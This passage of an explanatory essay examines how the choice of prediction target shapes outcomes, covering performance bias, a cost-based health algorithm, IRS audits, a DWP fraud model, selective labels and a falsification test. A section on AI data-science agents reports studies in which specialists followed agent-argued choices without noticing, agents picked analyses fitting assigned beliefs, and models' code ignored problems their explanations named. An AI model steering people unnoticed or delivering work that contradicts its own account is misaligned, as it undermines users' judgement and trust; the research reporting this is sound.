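| No recommendations | Trade-off | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.75 (p = 0.066) |
| No recommendations | Relevance first | no figure given | 1.14 | no figure given |
| Performance first | Trade-off | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Performance first | Relevance first | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

These are large effects. If the choices in each group follow a bell curve, a g of 1.16 means the average user of the trade-off version picked a more relevant target than about 88% of people who had no recommendations.

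The figures in the fourth column are partly circular, because two versions displayed the text model's score and the researchers then graded everyone's choice by the same score. The last column avoids this by using participants' own judgements. Before choosing a target, participants had compared 30 random pairs for relevance, and Guo and colleagues used these answers to give each target a score β, where the chance that people prefer target i to target j is e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ). On this measure, the performance-first group still chose clearly less relevant targets. The group without recommendations matters most for the wider question, because nobody steered its members towards accuracy. Its result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

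Guo and colleagues also tracked which targets people looked at. On average, people without recommendations began with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. People with the relevance-first version drifted too, but stopped at a higher level of relevance. The performance-first group moved towards more relevant targets but stayed close to the easily predicted ones at the top of its list.

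Eighteen participants felt that the program's rankings or ratings had biased their choices, and some noticed that they had weighed relevance and sensitivity differently in different versions. But in every version, participants on average rated their final target "moderately relevant" and said they had given relevance and performance similar weight. One participant described changing a choice after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then deciding on reflection that "there's a reason that this could be relevant". Someone who reasons this way can move far from the goal without feeling that they have given it up.

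Guo and colleagues call this tendency performance bias. Like Guerdan and colleagues, they think people favour performance because it comes as a single number. They found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the study with 20 participants, where recommendations based on performance sped up decisions but led people to less relevant targets.

### How much the experiment can show

Every version of the program gave participants a sensitivity score, so the experiment doesn't compare people who see such scores with people who don't. Adding information about relevance changed participants' choices, which is good evidence that the display matters but only indirect evidence that accuracy scores pull people away from the goal.

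The way the data were arranged can explain the drift itself. Guo and colleagues selected the mental health outcomes so that the more relevant ones were harder to predict. They couldn't find a similar set for academic performance, so they reused the mental health data and renamed the columns, giving the most relevant name to the outcome that was hardest to predict. Anyone who starts from the most relevant target and tries others will therefore tend to see relevance fall and sensitivity rise, whatever their motives. Participants' final choices are better evidence than the path they took, because they could always go back to where they had started. The design also means that the study can't be used to estimate how often real projects face such a conflict.

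Sensitivity is an odd measure to use alone, since a model that flags every student has a sensitivity of 100%. Joining two outcomes with "or" also labels more students positive, which can raise sensitivity even if the model is no better at telling students apart. A team that also looked at false alarms might have found some of the "high-performing" targets less attractive.

Students with 15 minutes and no stake in the result may also be easier to sway than a hospital's analysts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have a clearer sense of what makes a model useful and pay less attention to its scores. But several of the experienced data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed kept a fixed minimum AUC while compromising on validity, so scores can probably sway experts too.

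A relevance score may not solve this problem either, because it compares the wording of a target with the wording of the goal, and a column's name may be a poor guide to what it records. For example, "re-arrest" sounds close to "reoffending", but in a city where the police rarely catch offenders, arrest records would miss most reoffending. Participants liked the score partly because it saved them from judging relevance themselves, and one said that it let them think only about accuracy. If people use the score this way, it could replace their judgement instead of supporting it as intended.

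### When a less relevant target is the better choice

The word "bias" implies that participants should have chosen differently, but the study had no right answer. Giving up some relevance can also be worthwhile, as with early warnings of sepsis.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients will develop sepsis, and the hospital can build a model that warns of it 12, 6 or 3 hours before onset. The 12-hour model detects 30 of them, and treatment saves 20% of those, or 6 people. The 6-hour model detects 60, and treatment saves 15%, or 9 people. The 3-hour model detects 80, but by then treatment saves only 6%, or about 5 people. The hospital should choose the 6-hour model because it saves the most people, even though the 12-hour model is closer to what clinicians asked for and the 3-hour prediction is easier to get right.

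The choice of framing also affects how many false alarms staff get. Guo and colleagues describe a study by Lauritsen and others that compared four common ways of framing sepsis prediction. Depending on the framing, the data contained from 15 to 750 negative cases for every positive one. If a model finds 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones, staff will get about one false alarm per true alarm at the lowest ratio and about 47 at the highest. Making predictions only when staff routinely assess the patient, instead of at fixed intervals throughout the stay, reduces the imbalance. That framing gives up continuous monitoring, but nurses are more likely to keep responding to the alarms.

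In all these versions the model still predicts sepsis, and the hospital can measure what it gains and loses by counting patients. Predicting death in hospital would be a different kind of change, because patients also die of other causes and many survive sepsis. The switch from heart to kidney outcomes was also this kind of change.

A similar calculation could have helped the students in the experiment. Suppose 100 students are in distress, and 80 of them say they often worry about their mental health. A model that finds 60% of the worried students would reach 48 of those in distress. If 50 of the 100 are dissatisfied with their tutorials, a model that finds 76% of dissatisfied students would reach 38. The more predictable target reaches fewer students in distress, at least before counting students whom either model flags by mistake. But participants had no figures like the 80 and 50, only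 a text similarity score and a sensitivity score, with no way to convert one into the other. Most real teams have even less information. A team could estimate the missing figures by surveying a small sample of students in depth.

### When an AI agent formulates the problem

Guo and colleagues think that fast feedback makes the drift possible. When each target takes weeks to test, a team will probably try only a few, and those will be the most relevant. The participants without recommendations each examined about 15 targets in under seven minutes. AI agents, which write and run analysis code, make such trials take even less effort, and some now formulate the problem too. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a 2025 survey, has a category for agents that translate business goals into analytical tasks.

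Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models formulate such tasks correctly. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment services. In the child welfare task, hotline staff need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. The records include both investigated and uninvestigated cases, so a prediction model trained on all of them predicts the wrong thing, as in Tal's asthma example. One remedy is to train only on the uninvestigated cases.

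Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August 2026 did this or anything equivalent in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models tested in September got it right in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. They got it right in 78% of their employment responses, perhaps because researchers have written so much about that dataset. When the request explained in ordinary language how the decision affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models got it right in 448 of 450 responses. They evidently had the skill but needed a description of the goal.

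In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Most of these responses warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation, so a careful reader could have caught an error that someone who only ran the code would have missed. These failures are not performance bias, because Zhang and Coston never ran the code and so no accuracy score could have influenced the models. The fault Zhang and Coston studied also has a standard remedy, while the healthcare task kept medical costs as its outcome throughout.

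People may not correct an agent's choice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. One decision, Turner notes in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for. Across four analytical decisions, the specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, and they followed it 92% of the time when choosing the outcome measure, according to Zhang and Coston. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

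This agent was instructed to favor one measure, and the specialists were new to farming, so they had little reason to prefer either. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that even without such instructions, an agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A consistent preference like this could lead thousands of projects to choose the same target.

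Other experiments more closely resemble the search that Guo and colleagues worry about. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs about the question they had to answer. The agents tried many analyses and tended to choose final ones that fitted their assigned beliefs. An agent told to reach an AUC of 0.7 might search through targets in the same way. Fixing the target in advance removes only part of an agent's freedom. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu specified the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and their agents still reached different conclusions.

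None of these experiments had an agent compare the accuracy of rival targets and then choose one, so whether agents show performance bias is unknown. Quick trials could also help, because an agent that can train 55 models in an afternoon can check each target against related outcomes or read a sample of case notes, if someone asks it to.

### A study that could settle the question

A better test would follow working teams through real projects and assign each project at random to one of three arrangements. Some teams would see accuracy scores for every target as they worked. Others would rank their candidate targets and write down a minimum standard of validity before seeing any scores, a comparison the student experiment lacked. The rest would see accuracy alongside evidence of validity, such as a review of 200 patients' notes. Within each arrangement, half the teams would use an AI agent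 and half would work at their usual speed, to show whether faster trials increase the drift.

The researchers would record every target a team tried, and people who know the field would rate the final choices without knowing their accuracy or how the team had worked. A less relevant target is sometimes the right one, so the researchers would also need a closer measure of the construct for a sample of people. They could then count how many patients in need, or students in distress, each team's model found. If teams that saw scores early chose less relevant targets but found just as many of these people, the drift would be a sensible compromise.

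By a common rule of thumb, such a study would need about 16 ÷ g² projects in each group to detect an effect of size g. That is 25 projects per group for an effect of 0.8, as in the student experiment, but 100 if the effect on professionals is half as large. Few hospitals or school districts start that many projects, so the researchers would probably need help from a large software vendor.

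## How much does the choice of target change decisions?

The choice of target matters in practice mainly when reasonable targets select different people for a job, loan or treatment. Sometimes they select nearly the same people, but in the best-documented case, a programme for very sick patients, changing the target almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could measure this in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* because they had a commercial algorithm's scores together with the health records of the people it scored, a combination outsiders rarely get.

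### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments to help coordinate their care and prevent emergencies. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

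The software used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. Insurers record what they pay for, so cost data was already available. Costs also seemed a sensible target, since sicker patients generally need and receive more care, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The rest of the industry also predicted costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did so.

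Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's costs in the following year, and to the diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital's records. They could therefore compare the score with both its target, cost, and the patient's health.

The algorithm did not use race as a feature, and it predicted its target, cost, well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

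Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Hospitals spent less on surgery and specialists for them, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to find transport or childcare. Trust may matter too, since in a randomised trial cited in the study, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because of the gap in spending, a model that predicts costs correctly will rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick white one.

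To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that changed its target should expect a smaller shift, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict. It also never brought in sick white patients who had also not been selected.

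### Six patients and a few places

To see how the cost target works, suppose Ann, Bea and Carl can see a doctor easily, and each of their chronic conditions leads to $2,000 of care a year. Dan, Eve and Finn find it harder to see a doctor, and each of their conditions leads to $1,200 of care a year.

| Patient | Conditions | Cost | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | $10,000 | 1 | 3 |
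| Bea | 4 | $8,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Carl | 1 | $2,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Dan | 7 | $8,400 | 2 | 1 |
| Eve | 6 | $7,200 | 4 | 2 |
| Finn | 3 | $3,600 | 5 | 5 |

With two places, ranking by cost selects Ann and Dan, while ranking by illness selects Dan and Eve. Eve loses her place to Ann, who is healthier, even though every figure in the table is correct. With three places, Eve loses hers to Bea, who has two fewer conditions. With four places, both rankings select the same people.

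Within each group of three, ranking by cost gives the same order as ranking by illness, as with the clinic that recorded a fixed share of each group's needs.

### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in their target. The targets were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the 3% of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

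| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on every outcome, so a team looking only at performance could have defended any of them. The differences still matter to a hospital that cares mainly about spending, because the chronic-conditions model captured about a quarter less of total costs than the cost model did. Avoidable costs may be a better target for such a hospital. Care programmes save money chiefly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so avoidable costs are arguably closer than total costs to both the financial and the medical goal.

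Doctors helped decide who enrolled in the programme, but they did little to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar risk scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each risk score, the share would have been 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the data, features or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study appeared, they were working on better measures of health for a later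 version of the product.

This strongly supports the view that better measurement can shrink the gap. The better target came from records the company already had, but it is still a proxy. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the hospital's records may miss more of their illnesses.

### How many individual decisions depend on the target?

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to count how many people would get a different decision under a different target, which a change in a group's make-up doesn't show. The study used a partly synthetic copy of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released because the real records were too sensitive to publish. Models for the three targets again each selected the top 3% of patients. For any given outcome, the share they captured varied by less than 5 percentage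 points, but the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than 10.

A hospital need not pick just one target. It can put the three predictions on a common scale and rank patients by

score = α₁ × predicted cost + α₂ × predicted avoidable cost + α₃ × predicted conditions,

where none of the weights is negative and they add up to 1. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and arrived at 0.05, 0 and 0.95. That is close to predicting chronic conditions alone, and the combined score still captured each outcome reasonably well.

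The weights can also be used to measure how much the choice matters. Suppose a programme has k places. A person's case is ambiguous if one acceptable model ranks that person in the top k and another doesn't, and top-k ambiguity is the share of people whose cases are ambiguous. With several targets, every set of weights gives an acceptable model. In the invented example with two places, Dan always gets in, because only Ann ranks above him on either measure. The other place goes to Ann or Eve depending on the weights, so their cases are ambiguous. The ambiguity is therefore two out of six, or 33%.

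The choice of model can also be ambiguous for a single target, because several formulas may fit the data almost equally well. To study this ambiguity, Watson-Daniels and colleagues counted a model as acceptable if its error was within a small margin of the best model's. They asked what share of the people selected by the best model would lose their place under another acceptable model.

The choice of target mattered more than the choice among good models for one target. Ambiguity across the three targets was nearly 5%, while within a single target it levelled off slightly above 2% for total costs and just above 1% for chronic conditions. The comparison is rough because the single-target formula divides by the number of people selected, while the multi-target formula divides by everyone. A common denominator would probably make the difference larger.

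Most patients are healthy enough that no weighting would give them a place, which is why nearly 5% may sound low. The share of selected patients who keep their places whatever the weights is more useful. It was more than half when the programme took the top 10%, and smaller when there were fewer places. The hospital could offer those patients places without agreeing on a target, and concentrate its discussion on the others.

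The result covers only one dataset, three related targets and linear models. If a hospital also considered a less closely related target, such as how much patients would gain from the programme, it might find fewer cases where every target leads to the same decision.

### Whether people owe tax, or how much

Medical cost is a misleading target because it measures illness poorly in some patients. In tax auditing, the choice of target can change which people get attention even when the same audits measure both targets. A tax authority can predict whether a return understates the tax due, or by how much. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of being $500 short, and another has a 30% chance of being $20,000 short. The first is more likely to be wrong, but its expected shortfall is $450, compared with $6,000 for the second.

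Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two targets with the help of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits some taxpayers at random for research, so the 71,900 cases they used, from 2010 to 2014, were not limited to people already under suspicion. In each comparison, a model selected 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year. A return counted as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200.

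| Method and target | Revenue recovered | Audits that found no significant shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Flexible model, whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Flexible model, how much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The simple model resembles the kind the IRS has historically used, while the flexible one is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When the flexible model predicted whether a return was wrong, it led to far fewer fruitless audits than the simple one but recovered half as much money. Its audits fell mostly on people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and none fell on the top fifth. When Black and colleagues had it predict the amount instead, audits shifted towards high earners and recovered more than three times as much money as before. They also added standard fairness constraints to the model with the yes-or-no target,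 and every constrained version recovered less money than the unconstrained one.

Predicting the amount would lead to more audits of honest taxpayers. About 262,000 audits a year would find no significant shortfall, compared with 39,000 under the flexible yes-or-no model. Audits take time and can delay refunds that poorer families need for rent, although predicting the amount would lead to fewer audits of those families. An agency that cared mostly about leaving honest people alone could reasonably prefer the yes-or-no target.

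The rule for using the predictions can matter more than the target. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost the IRS up to 41 times as much as its cheapest audits, many of which it carries out by post. Black and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed budget of $125 million and ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar spent. Every model then selected mostly low-income taxpayers, whichever target it was trained to predict. Changing the target would do little for those taxpayers unless the IRS also changed its budget or its rule.

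Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's actual models, and earlier research suggests that random audits miss some evasion by the rich. Their exact figures may therefore be wrong, but detecting more of that evasion would probably strengthen the case for predicting amounts.

### A British model for detecting benefit fraud

An audit can find a shortfall, but fraud depends on what the person intended, which is much harder to record. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a benefit claim as its proxy for fraud, so it counted honest mistakes as fraud too.

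The department's own documents are less clear about the target. Its best-known model checks requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first benefit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the output as the probability of fraud and the target as "based on historic Advances outcome data". DWP withheld most details of that data, saying they could help criminals. A fairness assessment with the same main title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a caseworker then refuses the advance. A refusal is a closer proxy for fraud than an inaccuracy is, but caseworkers might also refuse people who were confused or could not produce a document.

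The model refers high-risk requests to caseworkers, who don't know that it chose them. Between April 2024 and March 2025 it referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers refused the older group's referrals 0.58 times as often. It referred foreign nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and caseworkers refused the two groups' referrals about equally often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and said it would retrain the model. DWP considered it fair enough to keep using in the meantime, partly because a person always makes the decision and a wrongly flagged request typically takes only one extra day.

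Two groups could have the same refusal rate but different rates of fraud. Suppose caseworkers refuse 20 of 100 referrals in each group. In the first group, 15 of those refusals involve fraud and 5 involve mistakes. In the second, 5 involve fraud and 15 involve mistakes. The model would look equally accurate for both groups, although it found three times as many cases of fraud in the first.

In a letter to MPs, DWP said it had no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests were fraudulent. It therefore lacks the kind of evidence that let Black and colleagues compare targets in the United States. Nobody has published a version of the British model trained on proven intent, so the case shows how a target can mix fraud with error, but not how many decisions this changes. The model's direct results have been modest. It led to about 7,000 refusals and saved less than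 £5 million over three years, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026).

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined complaints about nationality and closed the matter in August 2026. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That rules out one direct route to unequal treatment, but the choice of target could still cause it, as it did in the American health algorithm, which did not use race.

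### When the target matters most

The choice of target matters more when a programme can select fewer people. Suppose two targets produce scores that follow a joint normal distribution with a high correlation of 0.8. If the programme takes the top half of people, about 80% of those selected using one score would also be selected using the other. The overlap falls to about 56% if it takes the top tenth, and to about 37% if it takes the top hundredth. A high correlation across everyone is therefore weak evidence that the choice of target matters little for a hospital with places for 3% of its patients, or for a tax agency that audits fewer than one person in a hundred.

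Scarcity alone would spread the disagreements between cost and illness across both groups. They fall on one group when the proxy's errors differ between groups. Barocas and Selbst thought this was one way a target could cause unlawful discrimination. If each condition cost $2,000 to treat in all six invented patients, cost and illness would rank them identically, no matter how few places there were. If costs varied at random, some patients would lose out unfairly, but neither group would lose out as a whole. Dan, Eve and Finn are at a disadvantage because their costs all understate their illness for the same reason.

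Before a team argues about which target is right, it can find out with little effort how much the choice changes who is selected. It can train a model for each candidate target, use each model to select as many people as there are places, and compare the lists overall and by group. If the lists nearly match, the team can choose the simplest target, provided the candidates don't all share the same fault. If the lists differ, somebody has to decide who has the stronger claim to a place, and the team can see from the lists which people that decision affects.

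## Can the gap be detected in the data at hand?

Comparing the people selected under different targets can reveal differences between the targets, but not a fault they all share. The measurement view depends on noticing such faults, since a team can't correct an error it doesn't know about. A held-out test won't reveal them, because its labels have the same faults as the training labels.

Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are ill, and that doctors have diagnosed 100 of them and nobody else. A model that reproduces the diagnoses exactly will score 100% when tested against them, but it will miss half of the ill patients. A model that flagged all 200 and nobody else would be better, but its accuracy would be only 90%, because the 100 undiagnosed patients would count as false alarms. A team that chose the model with the higher score would choose the worse one.

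The records would look the same if only 100 patients were ill and the doctors had found them all, so no calculation on the diagnoses and features alone can distinguish the two clinics. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same point about groups. If the records show less of a disease in one group, its members may be healthier or doctors may miss more of its cases, and observational data can't show which. A model may still learn the right pattern if doctors miss patients purely at random, but if they mostly miss people who rarely visit, it will learn that such people are healthy.

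Sometimes a dataset contains a second measure with different flaws, such as the laboratory results in the study of the cost-based care programme, but the two measures may still have some flaws in common.

Faulty test labels can also distort comparisons between groups. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on scans. Each scan had one outline from an expert and another from existing software, which was less accurate for younger women. Parikh and colleagues scored a model from 0 to 1 by how much its outlines overlapped with these reference outlines. The model scored 0.040 lower on the youngest women than on the oldest when the experts' outlines were the reference, and 0.056 lower when the software's were, so the software's outlines exaggerated the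 gap by 40%.

The distortion can also go the other way. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels of face photographs. As they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the true gap between groups grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4 to 10.0. Anyone relying on the measured gap would have thought the model was getting fairer. In both studies, the researchers could see the distortion only because they also had better labels.

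### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Some labels are missing because of an earlier decision, a problem researchers call selective labels. A bank learns whether a person repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases them, which was the difficulty in the New York bail study.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. Where a model was stricter than the loan officers, he could check whether the borrowers it would have refused had repaid. Where the model was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so he had no repayment record to check.

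Suppose a model would approve 300 loan applicants. Loan officers had approved 220 of them, of whom 22 defaulted, and refused the other 80. The default rate among the 220 is 10%, and applying it to all 300 assumes that the other 80 would have defaulted at the same rate. If all 80 would have repaid, the true rate is 22 out of 300, or about 7%. If all 80 would have defaulted, it is 102 out of 300, or 34%. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions, and the range widens as the model approves more applicants whom the officers refused.

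In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure the error from testing models only on accepted borrowers, because a lender in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random. In that random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the normal way. When the researchers tested models only on accepted borrowers, their estimates of the AUC were typically off by about 0.12. In a simulation, the same kind of test gave an estimate that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the real figure was 21%.

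Reweighting the accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants barely helped. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a reweighted sample still contains none of the kinds of applicants the lender always refused. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue that standard corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

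Another method came much closer, with an error of about 0.01. It used the lender's existing credit scores to guess how each rejected applicant would have behaved, evaluated the model on all applicants, and averaged the results over many rounds of guessing. In simulations, even rather poor guesses were better than ignoring the rejected applicants. But the method adds an assumption about people whose outcomes nobody has seen, and the researchers needed the random approvals to find out how well it worked on real loans.

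### The abandoned coeliac project

The labels were also selective in a project that Guerdan and colleagues describe on coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick, not everyone the clinic wanted to screen. The project team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and gave up.

Most of the data scientists in the study changed their approach when they saw something go wrong, such as a low accuracy score. In this case the score was good, and the data scientist found the flaw by asking how patients had entered the dataset and comparing them with the patients the clinic would see.

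The untested patients matter because many people with coeliac disease don't know they have it. *Navigating coeliac disease diagnosis in primary care* (Harper, Banks and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that two thirds of British patients are undiagnosed. Undiagnosed patients may also differ from those doctors test. *Screen‐Detected Coeliac Disease in a Nationally Representative Cohort* reports on a Finnish study that tested 6,339 people regardless of symptoms and found 92 with undiagnosed disease. Anaemia is a known sign of coeliac disease, but only 14% of the 92 had a history of it, compared with 6% of people without the disease. A model that learned from patients tested because of anaemia could therefore miss most of the 92.

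A dataset with wider testing would have made the abandoned project possible, but the project didn't have one. *A model for predicting celiac disease among undiagnosed subjects* describes a model built with such data, from a Norwegian population study in a county where about 55% of cases had gone undiagnosed.

### Coston's falsification test

The statistician Amanda Coston proposes a test that doesn't require the true outcome. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, she asks whether a model predicts something it shouldn't at least as well as it predicts what it should. The reasoning resembles that of a placebo trial, in which researchers look for an effect where none ought to appear. It has five steps:

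1. The analyst names one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and a forbidden outcome that the model must not be predicting.
2. The analyst recalibrates the model's score separately for each outcome. On cases set aside for the purpose, a formula of the form 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A × score + B)) turns the score into a probability, with A and B chosen to fit that outcome.
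3. For each person, the analyst calculates how wrong each probability was. The usual measure is log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
4. The analyst ranks each person's losses from best predicted to worst and averages the rank of the forbidden outcome over everyone.
5. A computer shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times and recalculates the average rank each time. If at most 5% of the shuffles rank the forbidden outcome as badly as the real data do, the model passes.

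For example, a student's score might translate into a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white. If the student gets good grades and is white, the losses are 0.51 for grades and 0.05 for race, so the model predicted race better. If only one outcome is permitted, the analyst replaces the last two steps with a standard test of whether one loss tends to be lower than the other. An analyst who runs several tests must also use a threshold stricter than 5%, because each test is another chance to pass by luck.

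Coston applied the test to data on American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The forbidden outcomes were gender and race, and the data recorded race only as white or non-white.

She also tried adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict race from the model's internal representation of each student, and trains the model to make race harder to predict. The table gives the AUC of both models for each outcome.

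| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best predicted for only 2%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. The model trained to hide race also failed for race. The figure of 0.89 may not hold for law students in general, because the version of the data Coston used had lost some records, particularly those of non-white applicants.

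Her other example was COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. Courts may have good reason to consider age, but a score that only identified young people would add little to what courts could learn from defendants' ages. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

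COMPAS clearly failed the test for age. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 it needed after adjusting for two tests. An appendix lists the same comparison as a clear pass, so the result for race is too fragile to support a conclusion. A model that Coston trained on the same county's data also failed for age, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to COMPAS.

### What a pass or a failure means

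The test limits the chance that a model passes when it shouldn't, but not the chance that a sound model fails. Coston calls a failure inconclusive because the sample may have been too small. She advises collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the choice of target. She also warns against adjusting a model repeatedly until it passes.

A model can also pass because the analyst did not think of the right forbidden outcome. A hospital's cost model would probably have passed a test against race, because it predicted costs well and race was not its target. To catch the fault, somebody would have had to suspect that costs partly reflected access to care, and to have a measure of access. The test does not check whether the permitted outcomes are valid, either. The invented clinic's model predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly, so it would pass against almost any forbidden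 outcome while missing half of the ill.

A more technical objection is that the result may depend on how common each outcome is. About 93% of the law students in the data were white. A forecast that gives every student a 93% chance of being white uses no information about individual students, yet its average log loss is only about 0.25. For an outcome that splits students evenly, such as grades above the median, the best constant forecast has a loss of 0.69. The loss for race is therefore 0.44 lower before the model uses any information about individual students. When Coston compared race with a single measure of grades, the full difference was 0.50.

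Coston answers that recalibration removes the effect of base rates. She shows that without it, both the ordinary model and the one trained to hide race would have passed the test for race. But recalibration addresses a different problem. A raw score trained to predict an outcome that half the students have will look like a bad forecast of an outcome that 93% have, even if the score contains a lot of information about the second outcome. Recalibration corrects this by letting the forecast use the base rate, which makes a lopsided outcome easy to predict.

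One of Coston's checks supports the objection. She made high family income, which about 8% of students had, the forbidden outcome. The model could barely detect it, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for overall grades. The model still failed the check because its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. That is almost exactly the share of students without a high income, for whom a constant forecast of 8% would be nearly right. Coston also ran a control with overall grades as the forbidden outcome, and the model failed as expected, but this can't resolve the objection because both grade measures split students about evenly.

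The same effect can let a useless model pass. Suppose a model gives every student the same score, 90% of students pass the bar, and the forbidden outcome splits them evenly. After recalibration, the average loss is 0.33 for the bar exam and 0.69 for the forbidden outcome, so the model passes.

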